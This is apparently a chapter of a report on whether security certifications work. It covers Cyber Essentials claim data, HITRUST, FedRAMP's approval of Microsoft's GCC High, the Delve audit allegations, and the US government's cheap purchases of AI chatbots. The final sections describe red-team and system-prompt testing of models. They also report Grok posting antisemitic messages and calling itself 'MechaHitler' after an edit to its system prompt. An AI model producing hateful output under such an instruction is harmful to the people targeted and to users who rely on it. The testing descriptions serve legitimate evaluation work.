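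The number of hospitals found to have had a breach depends heavily on how researchers count. For 2005 to 2010, Angst and colleagues found 515 hospitals with at least one breach, while an earlier study by Kwon and Johnson had found 234 using the same databases. The totals probably differ because Angst and colleagues counted a breach at a hospital chain against every hospital in the chain. They also cite an estimate that only one breach in ten is discovered.

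Most of their breach records came from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a US non-profit that collects official notifications. Its *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) counts 36 states that require companies to report breaches to the attorney general or another agency, but only 21 that make the reports public. A vendor's location can therefore affect whether its breaches appear in the data.

A study can also make certification look useless if it counts breaches from before a firm was certified, because a breach may have been the reason the firm sought the certificate. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which interviews the same organisations in different years, found that those harmed by a cyber incident were more likely to improve their adherence to the Cyber Essentials controls.

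### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials covers five technical controls against common internet attacks. For the basic certificate, a firm completes a self-assessment, which a certification body verifies. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent assessor tests a sample of the firm's systems. Firms must renew both certificates every year.

The strongest evidence for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance claims. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) reports that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. The figure comes from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that oversees the scheme. Insurance claims are a better measure than breach notifications because firms receive money for claiming but get bad publicity for notifying. Comparing firms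 with the same policy also removes differences in what the insurance covers.

On the same day, the UK government published *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech in which the cyber security minister said certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim "than those without it". The speech doesn't say whether the uncertified organisations had the same insurance, so the 80% figure is the better one to use.

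#### Do careful firms simply choose to certify?

Few organisations have the certificate, so there could be substantial self-selection. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held one in February 2024. The 5% share in DSIT's breaches survey is higher partly because that survey leaves out sole traders. In the impact evaluation, certified organisations rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for those that had never been certified. They also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme.

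However, self-selection would have to be extreme to produce the whole gap. Suppose the certificate has no effect, and careful firms make a claim in 1% of years while careless firms make one in 10%. If 90% of certified firms and 10% of uncertified firms are careful, certified firms will make 79% fewer claims. If those shares are 60% and 40%, certified firms will make only 28% fewer.

The evaluation suggests that the split is milder, because many firms got certified for reasons other than caution. The most common main reason, given by 35%, was that a government contract required it. Careful firms probably account for part of the 80%, but seem unlikely to account for all of it.

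The insurance might explain some of the rest. Eligible firms get cover with the certificate at no extra cost, while firms without the certificate presumably bought theirs, perhaps because they expected trouble. Certified firms might also forget to claim on cover they didn't buy separately. Either would widen the gap even if certified firms were no more secure.

Even if certified firms make fewer claims because careful firms choose to certify, the certificate still helps a buyer find those careful firms. The reason for the gap matters much more to a government considering making the certificate compulsory, because careless firms would then have it too, and any difference due to self-selection would disappear.

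#### When firms had no choice

Firms that had to get certified offer a better test of whether the certificate itself improves security. St. James's Place, a British wealth manager, sells its products through more than 2,800 independent advice businesses. It required all of them to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and more than 1,600 did so within six months. In an interview published by IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the government, the wealth manager's head of cyber security said security incidents had fallen by around 80% since 2023.

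The advice businesses didn't volunteer, so self-selection can't explain the fall. But the interview gives no figures for similar firms that weren't subject to the requirement, and St. James's Place was also running training sessions, webinars and regional events about cyber attacks at the time, which may explain some of the 80%. IASME also has an interest in publishing successes. The matching 80% figures are a coincidence, since one compares incidents before and after the requirement and the other compares insurance claims between two groups.

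### HITRUST, SOC 2, FedRAMP and AI certificates

HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, publishes breach figures for its own certificate holders. Its *2026 Annual Trust Report* (2026) calls these "statistically proven outcomes". In the latest figures, from HITRUST's *The Cybersecurity Trust Crisis*, 99.62% of certified environments were free of breaches. The share has been above 99% in each of the past four years.

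An infographic from HITRUST (2026) compares its breach rate of under 1% with an insurer's survey in which more than 40% of organisations reported a breach. But HITRUST's rate counts "environments", which can be single systems within a company, and people may report breaches in a survey that never appear in official records. A fairer comparison may be with all the hospitals that Angst and colleagues studied, 97% to 98% of which had no recorded breach in each year from 2011 to 2013. The years, organisations and counting rules differ, so the hospital data can't show how well HITRUST works. They do show that a breach-free rate in the high nineties is normal when researchers count only recorded breaches in a single year.

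HITRUST could make a stronger case with data it may already have. It could publish breach rates for firms that applied and failed, or for its current members in the years before they were certified.

Researchers studying SOC 2 would have trouble finding a comparison group, because so many vendors that sell to large companies have a report. They could compare the reports instead. If an insurer collected reports from 2,000 clients and found that those with five or more exceptions made a claim in 6% of the following years, compared with 2% for those with none, the auditors' findings would help predict risk even though every client had a report. If both groups claimed equally often, buyers would gain little from reading the exceptions.

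In DSIT's evaluation, 42% of the 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five basic controls. A company can evidently satisfy an ISO 27001 auditor without having every basic control in place. These organisations had not sought Cyber Essentials, so their security may be weaker than that of ISO 27001 holders in general.

A study of FedRAMP would need the date of each service's certification, its security incidents before and after that date, and the incidents at similar commercial services that never applied. The dates are easy to get, but providers report incidents to agencies and FedRAMP, so the government would probably have to do the study itself or share the records with researchers. The study should also include services that were turned down or withdrew, since leaving them out would hide the effect of the review.

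Even with perfect records, researchers would need time to find out whether certified services are safer. Suppose that 2% of uncertified services comparable to the 557 certified ones on the Marketplace have a serious breach each year, and that certification halves the rate. In one year, a researcher would expect about 11 breaches among 557 uncertified services and 5 or 6 among the certified ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researcher would need around four years of data to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

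Studies of AI certificates such as ISO 42001 need a different measure of failure, because breach records don't cover how a model behaves. A researcher could give the same harmful requests to models from certified and uncertified companies in the same month and compare how often each complied. Testing each company's models before and after its certification would help separate the effect of the certificate from the habits of companies that seek one. These tests would produce results much sooner than breach records, because every response can be scored, whereas most services have no breach in a given year.

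### What separates the schemes

The schemes with the best results examine something that attackers exploit. Murciano-Goroff (2019) found that, among 213,810 American companies, those with older web server software were more likely to be hacked and to suffer a data breach. The software's age can be checked without judging how well the company is run. The Cyber Essentials controls are similarly concrete, whereas much of TRUSTe's certification concerned what a site disclosed in its privacy policy.

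Whether a company can lose its certificate also matters. Cyber Essentials certificates expire after a year. Kwon and Johnson found that the benefit against outside attackers was short-lived, which suggests that a one-off declaration isn't enough. TRUSTe's members also had to renew, but they had little reason to fear rejection.

It is less clear how much independent testing adds. BBBOnLine checked applicants more closely than TRUSTe and seems to have had better members, though the evidence for this is thin. The basic Cyber Essentials certificate relies on a firm's own answers, while Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing, and DSIT's 80% figure doesn't separate the two. Insurers could settle this by comparing claims at the two levels, since a large difference would show that the testing catches firms whose answers are wrong.

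Close checking is expensive, and BBBOnLine never managed to do it on a large scale. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and eventually closed the programme to new ones. Its less demanding Reliability seal had about 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy members. St. James's Place got more than 1,600 firms through Cyber Essentials Plus in six months, partly because each assessor had only five controls to check. But the firms could choose from more than 300 certification bodies, so a firm that wanted a lenient assessor could look for one, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform.

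## Microsoft's federal cloud approval and the Delve audit reports

Breach records and insurance claims show what went wrong after a vendor was certified, but not what the examiners did beforehand, which outsiders rarely learn. In March 2026, two cases gave outsiders an unusually close look at that work. In the first, federal reviewers spent years trying to understand a Microsoft product, failed, and approved it anyway. Internal documents support much of this account. In the second, an anonymous customer accused a start-up called Delve of producing audit reports with the auditors' conclusions already filled in. Delve denies the accusation.

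### How GCC High got onto the Marketplace

Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a suite of Microsoft's Office 365 services, including email and video meetings, for government bodies and contractors that handle sensitive information. Dudley and Burke's investigation for ProPublica drew on internal FedRAMP memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

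The Justice Department was the first to approve Microsoft's GCC High cloud service. The department allowed only US citizens to work on its systems unless it granted a waiver, so some officials were nervous about who might gain access to court and law enforcement records in the cloud. Its IT specialists thought GCC High could meet the citizenship requirement. Microsoft had an assessor examine the service, and the department did its own evaluation. Melinda Rogers, then the department's deputy chief information officer, approved the service in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department.

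Her decision also put GCC High on the FedRAMP Marketplace as "in process", meaning that FedRAMP hadn't finished its review. Even this listing was valuable advertising. Other agencies could use GCC High in the meantime, and many did, taking the Justice Department's approval as a signal that the service met federal standards. In the cascade model, the department was the prominent first buyer.

### Three years without a diagram

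The package reached FedRAMP in April 2020, shortly after the office began to look harder at what agencies sent it, because GAO had found some of their reviews lacking. FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for data flow diagrams. An email in a cloud service passes through many servers, and FedRAMP requires the provider to encrypt it on the way so that anyone who intercepts it sees only scrambled text. A data flow diagram shows each hop and where the system encrypts and decrypts the data, so it should reveal any unencrypted link.

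Microsoft told the reviewers that drawing such diagrams for every service in GCC High was too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where along its path the data was encrypted and decrypted. The reviewers supplied a template showing the detail they wanted, but Microsoft's diagrams never matched it. One former reviewer told ProPublica that they never got past Exchange.

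John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, blamed the programme for having no standard for the drawings. He conceded that the company had been "maybe incompetent" at producing them. Microsoft says it found other ways to share the information and gave FedRAMP comprehensive documentation. The reviewers respond that Amazon and Google routinely provided this level of detail.

People involved in building Microsoft's federal cloud services gave ProPublica another explanation for the missing diagrams. They said Microsoft had built the services on decades-old code, and its own engineers had struggled to map them. If that is right, the missing diagrams point to a problem with the product as well as the paperwork, since a company that can't trace its customers' data can't be sure that it encrypts the data at every step. Microsoft rejects the reviewers' comparison to spaghetti. It says that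 it runs an unusually broad platform and works continuously to isolate and harden its systems.

### What the assessors reportedly said in private

Microsoft hired and paid two assessment firms, first Coalfire and then Kratos. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 both firms privately admitted they found it "difficult to impossible" to get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. ProPublica's follow-up, also citing a former reviewer, reported that both firms recommended the product anyway.

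FedRAMP had invited all its assessors to send private messages of this kind, because it knew that a firm might not want to criticise a paying client in an official report. These messages gave FedRAMP information it would otherwise have missed, but they didn't change the official report, which agencies read when deciding whether to reuse a review. An agency could therefore see that an assessor had recommended GCC High without learning that the assessor had doubts.

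Kratos denies the account. It "absolutely refutes" that it would ever sign off on a product it couldn't fully vet, says Microsoft submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP requires, and doesn't regard its discussions with FedRAMP as a back channel. Coalfire asked for written questions and then declined to answer them. Microsoft says it knows of no back channel and that nobody would have needed one. The claim about these two firms therefore rests on a former reviewer's word. ProPublica has better evidence that the channel existed, because several people who had worked with FedRAMP described it.

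FedRAMP openly put Kratos on a corrective action plan because it thought the firm should push Microsoft harder. Such a plan can end with an assessor losing its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

GSA told ProPublica that paying assessors this way creates no inherent conflict of interest for professionals who meet ethical and contractual expectations. It said assessors should record any concerns as formal findings so that the provider can fix the problems. GSA didn't answer questions about the back channel. If GSA were right about the incentives, FedRAMP would have had little reason to ask for private comments.

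### FedRAMP ends the review

In the summer of 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud that FedRAMP had already authorized, and stole emails from the commerce secretary and other senior officials. The White House asked Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, for a briefing. Conrad told ProPublica that he left believing FedRAMP must hold Microsoft to the same standards as everyone else, and that FedRAMP would be blamed politically if hackers got into a service it had authorized.

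That October he told Microsoft the review was over. His staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions with the company, but still didn't have the diagrams. If Microsoft wanted an authorization, it would have to start again.

The 480 hours equal about twelve weeks of full-time work for one person, spread over three and a half years, so most of that period was spent waiting. The reviewers also had reason to worry about what they hadn't seen. According to the minutes of a meeting with Justice Department officials, one reviewer said that every time the team saw inside one of Microsoft's "black boxes", it found a problem.

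### How use became the reason for approval

Microsoft turned to its customers for help. A Justice Department official told ProPublica that Bergin had urged the department to "throw around our weight" on the company's behalf. In December 2023 the two sides met at GSA's headquarters. Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, sat beside Bergin and criticised FedRAMP's work. Bergin argued that the assessor and the Justice Department had already reviewed GCC High and that FedRAMP should essentially accept their findings.

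He had a point. FedRAMP approves the assessors, so if it didn't trust an assessor's answers, he said, it should have taken the matter up with the assessor. But FedRAMP's review was supposed to catch mistakes in the two earlier reviews, and it can't do that if it has to accept their findings.

Fear of blame now gave officials opposite incentives. Conrad expected to be blamed if he authorized a service that hackers then entered. Rogers had won praise for modernizing the department's IT, and without FedRAMP's approval she would have been the official responsible if anything went wrong with GCC High. Rogers, whom Microsoft hired in 2025, says through the company that she stands by her evaluation and that FedRAMP wrongly dismissed extensive work by the department. Microsoft says there was "absolutely no connection" between her hiring and the decisions on GCC High.

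Use of GCC High kept spreading while the argument went on. The Pentagon requires its contractors' cloud products to meet FedRAMP standards, and Microsoft marketed GCC High as meeting them and sold it to companies such as Boeing. Some contractors began to worry that using it broke the rules, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay. Most of the pressure for a decision now came from people already committed to the product.

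FedRAMP's new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in the summer of 2024 with a new team. The team set aside the dispute about diagrams and examined the evidence Microsoft offered, but reviewed only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams. The reviewers found basic problems with how Microsoft scanned for security flaws and how quickly it fixed them. In their summary, they reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Microsoft says FedRAMP never gave it this feedback. When ProPublica read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning".

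FedRAMP authorized GCC High on 26 December 2024. According to the summary, the main reason was that a refusal would affect agencies already using the service. The team thought it "better value" to authorize it with conditions and continued oversight. In an attached cover report, FedRAMP listed the deficiencies, noted that the service carried unknown risks, and told agencies to review the package carefully and direct questions to Microsoft. ProPublica reported that such conditions weren't unusual in themselves, but that it was unusual to agree to them after findings like these.

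An example with invented numbers shows how a reasonable official could reach this decision. Suppose the reviewers think there is a 30% chance that a service has a serious flaw, which would cost each agency using it $20 million. The expected loss is then $6 million per agency. An agency that hasn't adopted the service should stay away, because it can choose a rival for an extra $2 million. Given the same evidence on security, an agency that has already moved all its email should stay and watch the service closely, because leaving would cost $10 million.

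FedRAMP's decision may therefore have been right for the Justice Department. But a Marketplace listing doesn't distinguish agencies already committed to a service from those still choosing. For those still choosing, the approval was weak evidence of security (a likelihood ratio close to 1), because the number of existing users would have pushed FedRAMP towards approval whether or not the service was secure. The useful information was in the cover report, which agencies could open but private buyers could not.

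The government published the approval but not the reviewers' doubts, which became public only when ProPublica reported them 15 months later. If the doubts had been public from the start, later buyers might have gone back to doing their own checks.

#### The engineers in China

One of the unknown risks became public in 2025, when ProPublica revealed that Microsoft used engineers based in China to help maintain government cloud systems, including GCC High. The Justice Department had wanted GCC High partly because it needed to keep foreigners away from its systems, and a department employee told ProPublica that officials there learned of the arrangement from the news. Microsoft accepts that its written security plan for GCC High didn't mention foreign engineers, but says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. It has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems.

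This is the clearest sign that the reviews missed something a customer cared about. ProPublica doesn't report a break-in at GCC High itself, so the case is much better evidence that the checking failed than that the service was insecure.

### What FedRAMP is for, and what it can afford

According to GSA, FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide for themselves. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who helped write OMB's 2024 memorandum, disagrees. The memorandum calls for an expert programme that can "analyze and validate" providers' security claims, and Mill says the public expects at least that when something goes wrong.

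GCC High did badly even by GSA's narrower standard. The 2024 reviewers complained that missing information would "impair the ability to make informed risk decisions". GSA didn't respond to ProPublica's written questions about the product.

FedRAMP has also lost much of its capacity to check cloud services. The Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency cut the program's staff and budget early on. When ProPublica published its investigation, FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. That is roughly $18,000 a year for each of the 557 services on the Marketplace.

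If all two dozen employees spent 1,800 hours a year each only on reviews, they could give 480 hours to about 90 services a year. By July, GSA had already announced 114 authorizations in fiscal year 2025. Most services should need far less time than GCC High did, and the automated checks in FedRAMP 20x may save more. But FedRAMP can't handle many disputes like the one with Microsoft, so it will probably have to rely more on assessors and on agencies, which often lack the staff for thorough reviews. ProPublica's former FedRAMP sources think the programme has become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA says it has "strengthened oversight and accountability mechanisms".

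### The accusations against Delve

Delve sold companies software to speed up their preparation for SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and compliance with HIPAA, the US law on health data. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023 to found it, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Delve also won a place at Y Combinator, a well-known programme that funds and trains start-ups.

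Oliver explains in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that only a licensed accounting firm can carry out SOC 2 tests and write the conclusions.

In March 2026, a pseudonymous author who had worked at a Delve customer alleged that the start-up had written the auditors' conclusions itself, given customers made-up evidence, and used audit firms that signed whatever they received (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The author had worked with people at several other Delve customers who had the same suspicions.

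#### Why a doubtful customer bought anyway

The article is also a rare first-hand account of a company copying others' choice of vendor. Delve quoted DeepDelver's company a "best offer" of $15,000 for a SOC 2 report. When Delve realised that the company might go to a competitor, it cut the price to $6,000 and included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (an attempt by hired experts to break in). The company signed, though in hindsight the author saw many red flags. Delve's salespeople had kept naming well-known customers such as Lovable, which makes software for building apps with AI, and the author reasoned that if Delve was good enough for Lovable, it must be doing something right.

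This is close to the evidence needed to show a cascade, though the low price, a 24-hour deadline and a wish to get the job over with also mattered. Lovable had probably inspected Delve's audits no more closely than DeepDelver had, since both were customers who needed a report.

The low price was a warning sign, as it was in Gujarat. If the whole $6,000 went to the penetration test, it would pay $30 an hour and leave nothing for the two audits. DeepDelver says Delve later accepted an automated scan in place of the test. Delve's two public statements don't mention the price or the scan.

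The author admits that their own company also behaved badly. It adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them, and it kept quiet when software gave false answers to customers' security questions. These admissions make the account more believable, since people seldom invent stories that incriminate their employers, but they also give the author a motive to blame Delve.

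#### The 494 draft reports

In late December 2025 someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's customers to say that a spreadsheet linking to their draft audit reports had been open to anyone on the internet. According to the email that DeepDelver reproduces, Kaushik replied that human error had made the document public and that the customers' audit reports were still valid. The group behind the article then analysed copies of the files.

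In one count of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about security software on laptops and other devices, and 492 shared a sentence with a grammatical mistake. Delve replies in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that similar wording is to be expected because compliance platforms commonly use a fixed set of controls based on published standards. It adds that the auditors supplied the templates. This is a fair reply about the shared sentences, since auditors do reuse standard text, and a mistake in a template will be copied too.

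Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type II, and all 259 recorded that during the audit period no security incident had occurred, nobody in an important role had changed, and no customer had left. If each company had a 99% chance of going three months without a significant change of staff, the chance that all 259 would do so is about 7%. At a more realistic 95%, it is about one in 600,000. The companies almost certainly didn't all have such quiet quarters, so the text must have come from a template.

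But the files were drafts. Delve says that licensed auditors independently test the controls and issue the final reports, and a draft might contain placeholder results for the auditor to replace. DeepDelver counters that drafts already contained conclusions for customers who hadn't yet described their own systems. This would suggest that someone wrote the conclusions before examining anything, though it wouldn't prove that an auditor later signed them unchanged. Oliver makes the same reservation, writing that the practice would amount to fabricating an auditor's judgment "if true".

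The main points of dispute could all be settled with records that Delve, its auditors or its customers should have:

| What DeepDelver alleges | What Delve replies | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions | Delve issues no reports; independent auditors do the testing and write the opinions | Signed reports compared with the drafts, and the auditors' notes on their tests |
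| The audit firms approved reports without real checks, and some hid behind empty US offices | The firms are independent, accredited and used by other platforms; customers can bring their own | The hours each firm spent per audit |
| Delve supplied fake evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place | The minutes were templates for customers to correct | How many customers submitted the templates unchanged |

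#### What Delve has conceded

Delve first replied on 20 March 2026. Four days later it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, TechInformed reported. In a longer statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers and wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standards. He said Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet those standards, putting customers in direct contact with their auditors, and halting any automation that touched audit work. Delve's first statement had described the firms as established and accredited.

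This suggests that Delve had found something to fix in the parts of its business that DeepDelver criticised, but it is not an admission of fraud.

Kaushik also alleged in his statement that the accuser was an attacker who bought Delve's product under false pretences, took internal data and used it for a smear campaign that mixed invented claims with selected screenshots. In December he had blamed human error for the leak. Both explanations might be true, since an attacker could have found a file that Delve left open. Kaushik calls the leaked document "our audit tracking spreadsheet" in the statement, so Delve accepts that the spreadsheet was its own. How someone obtained it has no bearing on whether the auditors did their work.

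### Security incidents at Delve's customers

In the same weeks, attackers planted malware in LiteLLM, widely used free software that connects applications to AI models. According to Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*, the malware stole login details and got in through another program that LiteLLM depended on. LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications through Delve and advertised them to business customers.

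Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had confirmed a breach linked to the LiteLLM attack. The breach may have exposed company and user data.

These incidents drew attention to Delve, but they are weak evidence about its audits. Delve claimed more than 1,700 customers. If 2% of them had a breach each year, about the rate researchers recorded among American hospitals, there would be around 34 breaches a year even if every audit had been perfect. An honest auditor might have asked how LiteLLM checked the software it depended on. But attackers can compromise even a careful company by tampering with a tool it has good reason to trust.

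If the accusations are true, buyers learned nothing from the reports and should go back to what they knew about each vendor beforehand, rather than conclude that Delve's customers are insecure. Scape, an AI company that used Delve, made this argument in *Our response to the Delve compliance report*, saying that its controls exist whether or not Delve verified them properly.

Scape also told readers that its current auditor, Accorp Partners, had been through peer review, a scheme of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants in which accountants check other firms' work. DeepDelver accuses Accorp, among other firms, of approving reports without proper checks. A buyer who wants to rely on Scape's audit therefore has to trust the peer review too, and would need to know whether it covered any of Accorp's SOC 2 work for Delve's customers.

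### The legal position and the customers who left

The coverage from March and April 2026 describes accusations and denials, but no criminal charge, regulator's finding or court ruling against Delve. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*, a blog post from a company in the same industry, describes a lawsuit over the Mercor breach, which it says affected 40,000 people. The post treats the unproven fraud accusations as established. In a lawsuit of this kind, a court could still order the companies to produce the signed reports and the auditors' notes.

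IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that Delve's customers may also be liable if the certifications they relied on are flawed. HIPAA applies to any company that handles covered health data, whatever its auditor concluded, and the most serious violations carry up to ten years in prison, as The Tech notes. About a month before the accusations appeared, the Journal of Accountancy told accounting firms that they could be liable for false claims others made on their behalf, and that accountants who broke the standards should be reported to state regulators.

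Before any court acted, Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways", and customers began to leave. According to Inc., Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, all well known among start-ups, announced that they were moving to rival platforms. Lovable had been one of the names that persuaded DeepDelver's company to sign with Delve.

The timing somewhat supports the theory that buyers fear blame. Hundreds of customers had received the private warning in December, but the prominent departures came after the public accusations in March, when staying had become embarrassing. But the March article also had far more evidence than the December email, so customers might have found it more convincing. Only three of more than 1,700 customers were named as having left, and that doesn't show how many others did.

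### Looking without seeing, and allegedly not looking

FedRAMP's reviewers asked the right questions about GCC High and recorded that they weren't getting answers, so an agency could learn of their doubts by reading the cover report. If DeepDelver is right, Delve's auditors asked no real questions, and the reports described tests that nobody had carried out. A buyer could not detect this by reading one SOC 2 report carefully, though someone who had seen several might recognize the wording.

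The remedies differ as well. Random repeat checks by a second firm, like those in Gujarat, should catch auditors who skip the work. They would have done little for GCC High, where FedRAMP sent in a second team that reached the same conclusion as the first, and FedRAMP authorized the service because agencies already depended on it. A deadline would have helped more. If FedRAMP had told Microsoft in 2020 to produce the Exchange diagrams within six months or lose its "in process" listing, far fewer agencies would have been using the service when FedRAMP made its decision.

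Prosecutors can also act more easily when someone lies than when nobody has the full information. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against a former Accenture employee, accusing her of misleading agencies about a cloud platform's security and hiding its faults from the assessors. She has pleaded not guilty. ProPublica found no public sign of a similar case over GCC High, which FedRAMP approved knowing how much information was missing.

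We can't tell from these two cases how often such failures happen. Both became known because someone leaked or disclosed internal records, and people tend to leak the records of reviews that went badly. GCC High was unusual in its size, its age and its owner's influence. Most FedRAMP applicants don't have a cabinet department supporting them in meetings. But a smaller service might be approved with the same gaps because nobody spends 480 hours reviewing it. The Journal of Accountancy warned about the volume of SOC reports signed within days or weeks across the profession, so the pressure to hurry wasn't unique to Delve, but we can't infer from that volume how many reports are wrong.

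An independent team could get a proper estimate by reviewing a random sample of 100 Marketplace services again with full access. If five had packages that the team couldn't follow, the share among all the services would probably be between 2% and 11%. If none did, it would probably be below 4%. Delve could supply a rougher figure for its own customers by publishing how many passed their free repeat audits with a different firm, and which controls failed. The customers who accept the offer may be the ones most confident of passing, so even an honest count would probably make the original reports look more reliable than they were.

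## AI chatbots approved for US government use

FedRAMP took more than four years to approve GCC High. In August and September 2025, GSA took less than two months to make deals that let federal agencies buy the leading AI chatbots, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still waiting for FedRAMP approval. Reporters often described these deals as approvals, although an agreement on price and terms shows little about whether the chatbots are safe.

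### Chatbots for a dollar or less

On 5 August GSA added OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of products that agencies can buy on terms GSA has already negotiated. This saves agencies months of negotiating their own terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025).

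GSA then negotiated discounts under OneGov, its programme for bargaining with technology companies on behalf of the whole government. GSA (2025) announced that each agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. Google, Microsoft and Meta charged less than a dollar, and on 25 September xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offered its chatbot Grok for 42 cents per agency for 18 months. Anthropic also charged $1 until 2026, when the President ordered agencies to stop using its products.

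An agency still has to decide whether to use a chatbot it can buy this way, but the headlines made the deals sound like more than a way to buy the chatbots. Bloomberg Government reported the 42-cent price under the headline *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025), and Axios' *Trump admin to use Elon Musk's Grok chatbot for government business* (2025) reported that the administration had approved Grok for official use by every agency. In GSA's own press release, Musk said xAI's models were "now unlocked for every federal agency". A company that saw only the coverage could easily conclude that the government had examined Grok and found it fit for official work.

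The low price also makes these purchases weak evidence for other buyers. The CIA showed a strong preference for Amazon by being willing to pay far more for it than for IBM, whereas an agency that buys Grok for 42 cents risks some staff time and almost no money. A bank would learn little about Grok's quality even from 20 such purchases.

The vendors gave up a lot of revenue to get these customers. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* lists the normal licence fee as $15 per user per month. By GSA's count, the AI deals have reached about 3.5 million federal employees, whose licences would cost $630 million a year at that price. The vendors presumably hoped that agencies would pay more once they relied on the tools. OpenAI's second agreement, due to start in October 2026, replaces the $1 price with a 50% discount on usage.

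### What GSA and the Pentagon tested

When GSA announced the ChatGPT and Grok deals, it described prices, training and support, but no tests. Its officials did say that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had been vetted for performance and security, according to CDO Magazine's *US Adds OpenAI, Google, Anthropic to Approved Federal AI Vendor List* (2025).

GSA gave more detail about the tests for USAi, a platform it launched in August 2025 so that agencies could try models before buying them. An official said in FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies* that each model first goes through three evaluations. One checks safety, including whether the model produces hate speech, another scores its answers to questions, and the third uses red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find weaknesses.

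GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described the method in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. Testers first run a model without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer or customer places ahead of a user's messages, then with one, and finally with a "negative" one. These tests do examine model safety, but GSA shows the results to agency administrators inside USAi, where the insurer from the opening example has no account.

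Earlier, on 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) gave contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million on each contract but did not promise to spend that much. CDAO described no testing, and said the awards showed that the Pentagon could buy "at the speed of emerging technology".

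Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than these awards allowed. She accepted that some experimental projects don't need them, but argued that these did, because the Pentagon planned to use the models for critical national security problems. The Pentagon might reply that a development contract pays for prototypes, which it can test before anyone relies on them. If so, the awards show only that it wanted to try the four companies' models.

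xAI's award seems to have come together especially quickly. The Deep Dive's *Elon Musk's xAI Wins Classified Pentagon Access* recounts an NBC News report in which Glenn Parham, a former technical lead at CDAO, said there had been no discussions with xAI before he left in March 2025. If he was right, the Pentagon had about four months for both the negotiations and any testing that went with them.

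### Grok

Grok is the most revealing case because government staff did test it and then disagreed in public about whether to use it.

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Someone had apparently added an instruction to its system prompt not to "shy away" from certain claims. xAI removed the posts, apologised and blamed a code update. xAI also announced that "every federal government department, agency, or office" could now buy its products because it was on an official supplier list. By mid-August that listing seemed to have lapsed. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* found that the reseller Carahsoft had removed xAI's federal offering from its website, and cited a Wired report that a deal with GSA had fallen through after the posts.

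According to Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*, Wired later obtained emails in which Josh Gruenbaum, head of GSA's purchasing arm, told staff that Grok had to go back on the schedule "ASAP per the WH" (the White House). GSA announced the 42-cent deal about a month later.

That day a GSA official described the testing in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The agency's AI safety team had examined Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the reported problems, looked for their root cause and checked for systematic bias. The chief data officer's office then decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines.

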